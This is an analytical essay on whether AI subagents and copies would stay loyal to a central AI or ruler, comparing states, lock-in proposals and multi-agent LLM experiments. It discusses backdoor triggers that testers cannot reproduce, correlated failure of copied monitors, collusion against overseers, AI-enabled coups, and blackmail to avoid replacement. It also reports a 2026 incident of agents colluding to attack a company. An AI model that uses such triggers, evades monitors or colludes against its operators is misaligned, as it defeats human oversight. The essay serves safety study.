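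| Imperfect monitoring | Auditors in Java could rarely prove theft | Delegation | Partly: a supervisor might read an agent's internal states, at a cost |
| Separate control of resources | Soviet republics kept the taxes they collected | Delegation | Largely, if the agents can work without controlling anything |
| Belief that others will defect | Soviet officials took assets before their colleagues could | Delegation | Partly: copies could check each other, but a shared flaw would affect them all |

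Old age is a fairly weak limit on how long dictators rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, presumably because something else usually removes him first. The paper also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. These claims are compatible, because insiders might overthrow immortal rulers nearly as often as mortal ones, while the regimes that survived would change their aims less. An immortal ruler would still need enforcers, so his hold on power would depend heavily on whether AI enforcers were more loyal than human ones.

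### Goals that survive copying

Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. Founding such an institution could be what they call lock-in, an event after which far fewer futures remain likely. They do not claim that anyone will build one.

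Governments change their aims partly because each generation passes them on imperfectly. A computer can reduce copying errors by storing several copies of the same information and using the value that most of them share. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, at least two have to flip before the majority is wrong, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million.

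People can disagree about what a goal means in a new situation even when they have a perfect record of it. Lawyers still argue about constitutional clauses that nobody has changed for two centuries. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing whole minds. In a hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, so that the ruling would depend less on any one summary of the case.

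They then divide rebellions into those that a regime's essential supporters launch or allow, and those that succeed even though the supporters resist. The Romanian uprising of 1989 succeeded because soldiers allowed it to. If AGI systems that shared the institution's goal replaced the soldiers, police and officials, no essential supporter would be left to betray it. Rebels would have to defeat loyal forces, which would be hopeless against a sufficiently powerful institution.

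AGI might also make promises binding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, and give them the military power to enforce it. Burhan and Hemedti had no such enforcer in Sudan, and neither do dictators who promise their generals a share of power. But each side would need to understand the system well enough to be sure that the other had not hidden an advantage in it.

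### What shared goals would save

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. A company of 10 people has 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mislead each other, while a company of 100 has 4,950. If all the workers were copies of an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all the costs that come from differing values would disappear.

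A factory manager may hide information from head office because their goals differ. If he expects head office to cut his request for steel, he asks for more than he needs. Head office knows this and cuts the request, sometimes too far. A copy that shared head office's goals would gain nothing by exaggerating, so head office could ask it what it needed. Dai sees no objection, on efficiency grounds alone, to having copies of one AGI run the whole economy, and thinks that some countries might nationalise everything for this purpose and outcompete the rest.

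Honest reports still take time to write and read, though. If a million copies each send the centre one page a day, the centre has to read a million pages a day or rely on summaries, which may leave out a fact that later turns out to matter. With summaries, the centre would be acting on its delegates' judgement of what was important, although this would not cause a coup.

Some writers expect even this limit to weaken. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes companies in which millions of AI copies share everything they learn, so that the company looks like a single intelligence from outside. In *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, an AI that has mastered contract law passes the skill on by sharing the relevant weights, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns. One reply to that essay is that this may not work once AI systems learn continually on the job,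 because two copies that have changed in different ways might no longer be able to share skills by copying weights.

In his paper on emulations, Shulman described benefits beyond honest reporting. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation's state when it was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity on short tasks several times, but that an emulation that wanted to go on living would try to escape.

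Some of them might agree because not everyone regards this as death. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman also gives a reason for an emulation that cares only about its own future selves to agree. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally. If B and C later fight over resources, the fight works against A's wishes whichever of them wins. A therefore does best by arranging, before the copies exist, for B and C to care equally about each other.

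Without such changes, copied humans could well become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals often refer to the person who has them. Even perfect copies of a man who wants to be happy would want different things, because each wants happiness for himself. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues prefer purpose-built AI to brain emulations for building a stable institution.

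### Does alignment hold in every copy?

Purpose-built AI would remove the rivalry only if its designers could control its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* defines an aligned system as one that is good at achieving the institution's goal and never deliberately harms the institution, though it may fail by accident. Nobody yet knows how to build AGI that reliably meets this standard. Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their claims about storing information, but less certain that AI systems would remain faithful to the stored goal.

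They do think that lock-in would require only a relatively easy form of alignment. The AI would not need to be smarter than people, and its goals would not have to match its creators' exactly. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

An institution would gain that last advantage only after it became dominant. Before then, slow methods would be a handicap. Shulman describes how competition could force everyone to adopt a software change that made emulations more productive, even if it also made them more likely to go mad or change their values. The winner might therefore be the system that had checked its agents least, and it would still have those agents after the competition ended.

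Copying protects a goal from hardware faults, but the goal can still change as the agent learns. An agent that runs a port for a year learns about ships, weather and smugglers. If its goals are mixed up with its knowledge, as human values seem to be, some of what it learns may change those goals. The concepts in its instructions may shift too. For example, an agent ordered to protect the voters would have to decide whether a copied voter still had one vote.

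Finnveden and colleagues, like Shulman, suggest returning agents often to a tested state. The institution could also have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, or have several agents do the same job and follow the majority. If the port manager goes back to its original state every week, it forgets the smugglers, but if it keeps its memory, its supervisor knows less about the port than it does, much as a ruler knows less than his generals. Finnveden and colleagues accept that such supervisors could not judge every action correctly, but think the supervisors could still prevent catastrophic ones.

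An institution that wanted above all to avoid drift could stop investigating new philosophical ideas, or halt technological progress altogether, so that it never faced an unfamiliar dilemma. It could do this only if it had no serious rivals.

A supervisor could test an AI more thoroughly than any ruler has been able to test a general, by making ten thousand copies of it, putting each through a different simulated rebellion and seeing which ones were disloyal. Even so, an AI could pass every test and behave badly later if it could recognise a situation that the testers had no way to create. For example, nobody can currently find the two prime numbers whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, but anyone who saw them could check them by multiplication. An AI could obey until it saw those two primes, and the testers would never trigger the bad behaviour because they could not find the primes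 to show it.

Reading the AI's internal states might reveal such a plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually develop highly transparent AGI. A system that took power before then would have to trust its agents on weaker evidence.

### Identical code, separate rewards

In Frank's model of policing, clones do not compete. That result applies to copies of an AI only if they also share goals, and two copies of a program can have opposite goals. When a chess program plays against itself, for example, each copy tries to beat the other.

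Suppose a hundred copies of one AI share a pool of computing time. If one copy takes an extra hour, its own work improves by 5 points, but the other 99 copies lose 0.1 points each, or 9.9 in total. The copy gains 5 points by taking the hour if the operators reward it for its own score, but loses 4.9 if they reward every copy for the group's total. So copies running the same code will act selfishly or with restraint depending on how they are rewarded.

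Operators could also mix the two. If a share s of a copy's reward depends on the group's total and the rest on its own score, taking the extra hour changes its reward by

(1 − s) × 5 + s × (5 − 9.9) = 5 − 9.9s.

It will leave the hour alone only if s is more than about 0.51. A small bonus for teamwork would make no difference here.

Operators have good reasons to reward copies separately. An agent learns slowly from a group's total score alone, because the total contains little information about what any single copy did. Separate scores also help operators find out which methods work. But if a company ranks its agents by individual score, deletes the worst half every week and replaces them with copies of the best half, agents that take computing time from their neighbours will spread, just as a fast-dividing cell spreads within a clump. This would undo the repression of competition that made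 the group look like an organism.

Identical agents can cooperate in one way that biological clones can't. A copy that knows the others reason exactly as it does can work out that if it takes the extra hour, they probably will too. All hundred would then end up 4.9 points worse off, so even a selfish copy might hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. It depends on the copies being nearly identical and knowing it, and it becomes less reliable as their experiences diverge. Copies could also use it to cooperate against whoever was in charge.

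### Why useful subagents need some independence

The centre could keep subagents identical, give them no goals of their own and make every decision itself, but then it would hardly need them. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are, so an agent in charge of a Martian power station would have to deal with a fire without waiting for instructions from Earth. On Earth, the delay may come from the time the centre needs to understand the problem.

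Many copies will have such jobs. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even developers who train only one AGI will have strong incentives to make many copies of it and let them interact. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* describes a similar problem inside one mind. A cognitive process that cannot do something directly may start a subagent to do it, but a subagent that is free to do anything is generally bad for the process that started it. Tight management normally makes open-ended inquiry harder, so the essay proposes selecting subagents for trustworthiness. A ruler would say the same about generals, but he would still have to find out which ones he can trust.

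The economist Robin Hanson thinks specialisation would undermine Shulman's superorganisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he argues that copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind with all their skills. A superorganism that used only short-lived copies of a single mind would keep its values uniform, but it would innovate much less, because the mind that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. If the copies adapted separately, their values might diverge too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort.

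Hanson also doubts that shared values would achieve as much as Shulman and Dai expect, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two ambulance drivers who both want to save as many lives as possible can still go to the same accident and leave another unattended. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values work together, and Hanson thinks using them would often be easier than making everyone's values the same. He concedes that workers copied from one intensively trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation, since families and firms share values more closely than nations do.

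Hanson's comparison with families and nations is weaker for AI, because people in different countries have different parents, schools and languages, whereas a billion copies of an AI could all start from one file. His argument about specialisation is stronger because it does not depend on how the copies start.

Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, treats multi-agent systems as the best candidates for practical superintelligence and compares them with states, which also unite different intelligences to achieve goals beyond any individual. On this view, the principal-agent problem inside such a system is an old one, for which political philosophy already offers some solutions. Elsner discusses how the preferences of a state's members limit what it does, through checks and balances and through legitimacy as the philosopher Hannah Arendt understood it. Arendt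 thought that a government's power depends on people's support, and that violence can destroy this power but cannot create it. An AI system that needed its parts to cooperate would be limited in the same way.

Elsner's comparison fits a system of specialists from several companies better than it fits a billion identical copies. Checks and balances also need agents that sometimes disagree. If one copy drafts a law and another reviews it, they may agree even when both are wrong.

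Perfectly obedient agents can still conflict if the people instructing them have competing goals. *Systems Analysis AI Alignment and the Principal Agent* argues that examining individual components is not enough, because AI systems work for several operators and stakeholders whose objectives compete. If a hospital's finance department tells one agent to cut spending and its safety department tells another to prevent infections, the agents will conflict over the cleaning budget even though neither has a selfish aim.

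The AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls a system like the hospital's a superagent composed of subagents when it is useful to treat both levels as agents with goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he says that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. He wants a theory that describes a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object and can represent conflict between the levels, including cases where the company gains agency at its employees' expense. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a good deal about conflict but had no common theory of it.

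Kulveit also applies the idea within a single AI, where one part might track helpfulness to the user and another harmlessness. He says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, while he tries to get his own desires to trust the whole. If he is right about AI, merging two systems might not end their conflict, because it could continue inside the merged mind.

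A reader of Kulveit's essay asked whether the alignment of the agent at the top was still what mattered most. The Soviet collapse suggests that it is only part of what matters, since the republics stopped paying for the union even though Gorbachev wanted to preserve it. But Kulveit has proposed a research programme, which is not evidence that the parts of an AI will work against each other. Most of these parts may have no goals worth modelling, just as a calculator has none.

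A designer could make it much harder for subagents to leave. Soviet republics already had land, factories and police forces when they stopped paying taxes. A subagent might have only a password that expired every hour unless the centre renewed it. The centre could then take back what it had delegated, as Rozov requires of a monopolist, and a rebellious subagent would soon have no computer to run on. But a broken connection would also stop loyal subagents, so those with urgent jobs would need longer-lasting passwords. Agents that controlled power stations or data centres might also be able to prevent the centre from cutting them off.

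### Copies that fail together

Human conspirators have to find each other. Suppose a general needs nine other officers for a coup, and each officer he approaches has a 20 per cent chance of reporting him. His chance of recruiting all nine without being reported is 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. Copies of one AI might not need to recruit, because a situation that leads one copy to turn against the centre may lead the others to do so at the same moment, with no messages for a monitor to intercept.

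This weakens the main defence that Finnveden and colleagues propose. They compare redundant AI systems to the two officers who must agree before some militaries launch a nuclear weapon, and note that redundancy removes *uncorrelated* errors. Two officers are unlikely to go mad on the same day, but a convincing forged order could fool them both.

Suppose five AI guards vote on whether an action is safe, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting a dangerous case wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will be wrong in about one in 100,000 dangerous cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all five will be wrong in one in 100. If a shared blind spot causes only one in ten of each guard's mistakes, the vote will still fail in about one in 1,000, a hundred times as often as with independent guards.

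Cancer usually begins in a single cell, and the healthy cells around it can sometimes contain it. But a flaw in the original AI would be present in every copy, including those meant to police the others. The flaw could come from an error in training or from an instruction that an engineer hid during training. It might stay dormant until an event that every copy could observe, such as the system first gaining control of most of the world's weapons. Testers could simulate that event, but they might not be able to make the simulation convincing.

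Uniformity also has an advantage. If developers find a flaw in one copy, they have found it in all of them and can replace them all at once, whereas a ruler who discovers one disloyal general learns little about the rest. But because identical copies share the same flaws, they are more likely to all defect or all stay loyal. In a system that controls every army, this risk outweighs the advantage, because it would be easier to survive many small betrayals than a defection by every copy.

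A designer could staff the police with a different AI from the one that runs the economy. The two would be less likely to share a flaw or the same goals, and the police AI might become a rival, as the Rapid Support Forces did in Sudan. The designer could try to give different AIs the same goals, but would then have to succeed at alignment more than once.

### Could AI guards free rulers from the guardianship dilemma?

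A human ruler might hope to escape the guardianship dilemma by replacing his guards with machines that have no ambition. Finnveden and colleagues' argument about rebellion implies that this would work if the machines were aligned with him. Soldiers could no longer overthrow him, and he would not have to choose incompetent commanders to feel safe.

It would also remove a protection that everyone else has. *AI-enabled coups* assesses the risk that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on other people to use force and run the government, according to the report. Machines that always obeyed would have kept firing on the Romanian crowds in 1989 and stormed the Russian parliament in 1991. The report argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one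 could happen even in an established democracy. Elsner also worries that computing could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions.

AI project leaders are on that list because somebody has to train and update the guards. Suppose a ruler replaces 10,000 soldiers with robots that run on one AI model, and 20 engineers can change the model. He no longer has to fear a colonel with a regiment, but one engineer with the right password could command the whole force. He could require several engineers to approve every change, or use a second AI to inspect the first. If he cannot understand the code, he is like Tirole's factory owner, who had to rely on an engineer's report.

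He might also be wrong about the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who used AI to take power would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because he would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A ruler with human guards can play one commander against another, but a ruler whose guards all ran the same model would have nobody to turn to if it failed.

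AI guards would therefore end the dilemma only for a ruler who could verify their loyalty and control who can modify them. Other rulers would face a threat from the people who maintain the software, or from the software itself, instead of from soldiers.

### Four predictions

These predictions are inferences from the history of states and the policing model. Each could turn out to be wrong.

How agents are rewarded will matter more than whether they share code. If developers train a hundred copies of one model to share a limited pool of computing time, the copies will take more of it and produce less in total when each is rewarded for its own results than when all are rewarded for the group's total. If they do equally well under both kinds of reward, identical code prevents competition better than argued here.

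Monitors made from the same model will miss the same things, so five copies of one model, voting by majority, will catch fewer dangerous actions than five different models that are individually as accurate on average. If the two panels did equally well, the worry about correlated defection would be much weaker.

Blocking agents' efforts to take more than their share will not discourage them unless failed attempts carry a penalty. Suppose an overseer blocks nine tenths of these efforts while the agents continue to learn. The efforts will not fall if there is no penalty, but a small penalty for every attempt will cut them by more than half. If they fall just as far without the penalty, Frank's model is a poor guide to AI agents.

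An agent that has kept its memory for several weeks will depart from its original instructions more often than a fresh copy doing the same tasks, and the difference will grow with time. If no difference appears even after months of varied work, a central AI could, unlike any ruler so far, count on its subagents to stay loyal as it gives them experience and independence.

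## What have experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents shown?

Several experiments bear on these predictions, though researchers designed them to answer other questions. The researchers give a small group of agents, built on the language models behind chatbots, a shared resource and some rules. They then record whether the agents fight, cooperate or obey a ruler.

### Nine agents and a sovereign

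The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would fight a war of all against all until they submitted to a single sovereign. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, looked for the same pattern among nine agents run by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and brought along any subordinates of its own.

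In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually came under a single ruler, in one run after 21 days. Across 85 runs, many with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1 per cent of actions before the agents united to 3.7 per cent afterwards, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent.

No subordinate could challenge the sovereign, because each had instructions to accept whatever its superior did and never to act against that superior. Only an outsider could have forced the sovereign to concede, and none remained once the last agent had submitted. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about coups.

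The instructions also encouraged the early fighting by describing the agents as self-centred, freeing them from ethical considerations and making victory in fights a source of status. Hunger is a poor explanation for so much robbery, because farming produced plenty of food on average. An agent's harvest was its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produced about 5 units of food on an average day of farming, five times what the agent ate.

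The eventual ruler did not have to be much stronger than the others. Under the formula for fights, an agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent won only about 55 per cent of the time. Agents conceded after repeated defeats, as their instructions advised, so an agent could become ruler through a lucky run of early wins. This process depended on the agents' memory. When Dai and colleagues cut it from 30 events to a single day, the agents took more than 90 days on average to unite, and sometimes did not unite at all. When they limited the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted.

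### Kings who emptied the pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares a group of equal agents with groups in which one agent has more power from the start. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. In the equal version, each agent may take up to $30 a round. In the "boss" version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, one agent also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first tells the others the size of the pool, and may lie.

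The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models, with five runs in each version.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

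Most of these kings ruled badly even judged only by their own earnings. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all earns $25, and the game ends. If he takes only $15, he earns $20 and the pool refills, so over 12 rounds he would earn $240. A king who knows he will rule for 12 rounds should behave like Olson's stationary bandit. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what the peasants left, and its games lasted one round.

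When asked in a separate test, all six models chose a sustainable strategy over immediate grabbing at least 92 per cent of the time, but most did not apply this reasoning when they played the king. GPT-4o and o3 did better. In the runs of theirs that Borah describes, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a stationary bandit would if he knew he was about to leave.

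All four agents in each game ran on the same model, but this did not give the king and the peasants shared interests. Borah did not test rewarding the king for the group's total, which would have shown whether the king's reward caused the result. The peasants also had no way to talk, punish the king or act together against him.

### Punishment and lawmaking

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents punish each other. Seven agents running the same model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally among its members. With all seven in one fund, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so it kept more tokens by free-riding. Each round, agents chose between two groups, one where members could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent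 or to give another agent 1, and one with no punishments or rewards.

Agents running Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment this one was based on. People in that experiment punished more than they rewarded, but the Llama agents hardly punished at all. Agents running o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could also pay to punish each other, but punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Cooperation in these games seems to have come mostly from the models' dispositions, and little of it from punishment.

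Rehm (2026) let agents make binding laws in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents fished in a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 fish a round to survive. They wrote laws as short programs and voted on them, and software carried out any law that passed. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs of each version.

When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups without laws. Given the number of comparisons Rehm made, this difference could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Lawmaking hardly helped then, and only 2.5 per cent of groups avoided starvation.

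Agents often proposed laws to exile a member, which would have let the others live, but voters in the shrinking-lake version passed only 3.4 per cent of them. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for exile laws they had proposed 85 per cent of the time when a test run showed that the law would remove someone else, but only 3 per cent when it showed that the law would remove them.

Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote. This dictator passed every exile law, yet only 15 per cent of groups avoided starvation, an improvement that could be due to chance. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units instead raised the figure to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Being able to compensate members seems to have mattered at least as much as being able to overrule them, though the comparison is rough because each version had 40 runs.

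The agents' self-interest was also easy to change. In a separate test, adding one sentence to their instructions could raise the share willing to vote for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A central AI might find such subagents easy to govern, but so might anyone else who could add to their instructions.

Rehm's laws enforced themselves, so bribery was as impossible as it is in Frank's model.

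### Competing for limited places

Some agents have to share a resource that no authority allocates, as driverless cars might when charging points are scarce. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents decide each round whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted demand from recent rounds, and its agent tended either to follow the prediction or to do the opposite.

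In one version, an added program grouped agents with similar tendencies into factions, usually two opposing factions of three and one agent on its own. When there was room for only two agents, overloads were 11.9 percentage points less frequent with factions than without. If all seven agents move together, demand jumps between zero and seven, but two factions doing opposite things partly cancel each other out. When there was plenty of room, factions made overloads slightly more common.

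Johnson compares the factions to the tribes of schoolboys in William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while members of the favoured faction won 84.2 per cent of the time. An agent also won by staying away during an overload, so the high win rate does not necessarily mean that the faction profited from the collective failure. The resource could serve a winner in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so about nine-tenths of the favoured faction's wins must have come from staying away.

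The title's claim about intelligence also needs a qualification. The simplest agents did best when places were scarce, but Johnson had set their chance of trying for a place to the number of places divided by the number of agents, while the learning agents did not know how many places there were. A designer with that information could therefore coordinate simple agents better than the learning agents coordinated themselves.

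### Subagents that know more than their supervisor

Many AI systems already have a supervisor that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the supervisor is in the same position as an employer who cannot see what the staff are doing.

They give three reasons. An agent sees documents and results that the supervisor does not. The numbers inside its model are very hard to interpret. And the agent may not pass on its reasoning, or may give an explanation that does not match what it did. The supervisor could ask for everything, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Rauba and colleagues add that a supervisor that could check everything with little effort would have little reason to delegate.

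Economists distinguish between workers who hide what they are like before they are hired and workers who hide what they do afterwards. An AI that behaved well in tests so that its developers would release it would be like the first, and a subagent that concealed a mistake or a plan from its supervisor would be like the second.

The usual remedy for hidden effort is to pay for results. In one example, a miner's find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works, and a fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. A $100 bonus for each $2,000 find gives him a reason and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

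This works because the owner knows that the miner wants money. A supervisor may not know what a misaligned subagent wants, or may be unable to offer it safely. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear what a contract between AI systems would mean. Their other remedy, limiting what agents can do, does not require knowing what the agents want.

Their argument also requires subagents to have different aims from the supervisor. The evidence they cite comes largely from staged tests, such as simulations in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. These tests show that a conflict of aims is possible, but they do not measure how often one would arise among subagents doing ordinary work.

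### Rules enforced from outside

Good behaviour by each agent may not be enough if the agents can gain by colluding. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes governing groups of agents through outside rules. A public "governance graph" would list the statuses an agent can have, such as good standing or suspension, and the evidence that moves it from one to another. It would also set out the penalties and how an agent could regain its standing.

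Members of the same team tested the idea on a simulated market in a companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of agents ran competing firms and decided how much of several goods to produce. Earlier research had found that such agents divide the market between them without being told to.

A simple example shows why they might. Suppose two firms sell tea and coffee, production costs nothing, and the price of each drink is 120 minus the total amount of it on sale. If both firms sell both drinks, each produces 40 of each, the price is 40, and each firm earns 3,200. If one sells only tea and the other only coffee, each produces 60, the price rises to 60, and each firm earns 3,600, a gain of 400 at its customers' expense.

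The team compared three versions, with 90 runs of each. Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In the third version, one program built cases from public market results and another imposed the listed penalties, and severe collusion fell to 5 runs (5.6 per cent). This fits the reasoning about bribes, since a ban without a penalty does not reduce the gain. In the tea and coffee example, the expected penalty would have to exceed 400.

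The test conditions favoured the proposal because the enforcers could see the market results and had no interests of their own. The measure of collusion also relied on market results, so agents may have learned to avoid the patterns that brought penalties while still holding back from competition in other ways. It would be valuable for another team to repeat the test with agents that can hide more.

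The firms in the simulation answered to a regulator outside the market. A single AI that controlled everything would face the further difficulty of having to build a regulator from its own parts, because there would be nothing outside it to fill that role.

### Agents that united against their principal

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

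Groups of AI agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion, according to 2025 research by Lewis Hammond and others that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe. Johnson's agents crowded a resource because they could not coordinate, and Borah's kings took what the peasants needed. The OpenAI agents worked together against the wishes of the company that ran them, which is closer to collusion among officials than to rivalry between them.

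Cooperation among subagents is therefore poor evidence that they are loyal. The Hong Kong police officers who divided bribes by rank also worked together smoothly. A central AI that saw little conflict among its parts might conclude that it had solved internal competition, when the parts had only stopped competing with each other. Some rivalry can protect a ruler. The kings Elias described were strongest when the nobles and the townsmen could not unite. Similarly, an agent that competes with its neighbours has more reason to report them.

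The comparison with corrupt officials is imperfect, because officials collude for money they can keep. These agents could not enrich themselves, so rules that take away personal gain might not have stopped them. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but some may never have had the chance, so this does not show that they would have refused.

### The missing experiment

None of these cases tests how long-lived agents with their own resources would behave under a capable central AI. The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* owned land but remembered only 30 events and could not rebel. Borah's and Rehm's games ended after 12 rounds. Johnson's lasted 500 rounds but had no central authority. The regulator in the market test was a fixed set of rules. OpenAI's agents answered to a human company, which could not read their intentions the way Beren and Shulman imagine a central AI reading its copies.

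A closer test would let agents keep their memories for months and control money or computers that the supervisor could not take back immediately. The supervisor would need to be at least as capable as the agents and able to inspect them, and the agents would need some way to replace it or leave. Researchers could compare groups made up of copies of one model with groups of different models, and compare rewarding agents for their own results with rewarding them for the group's.
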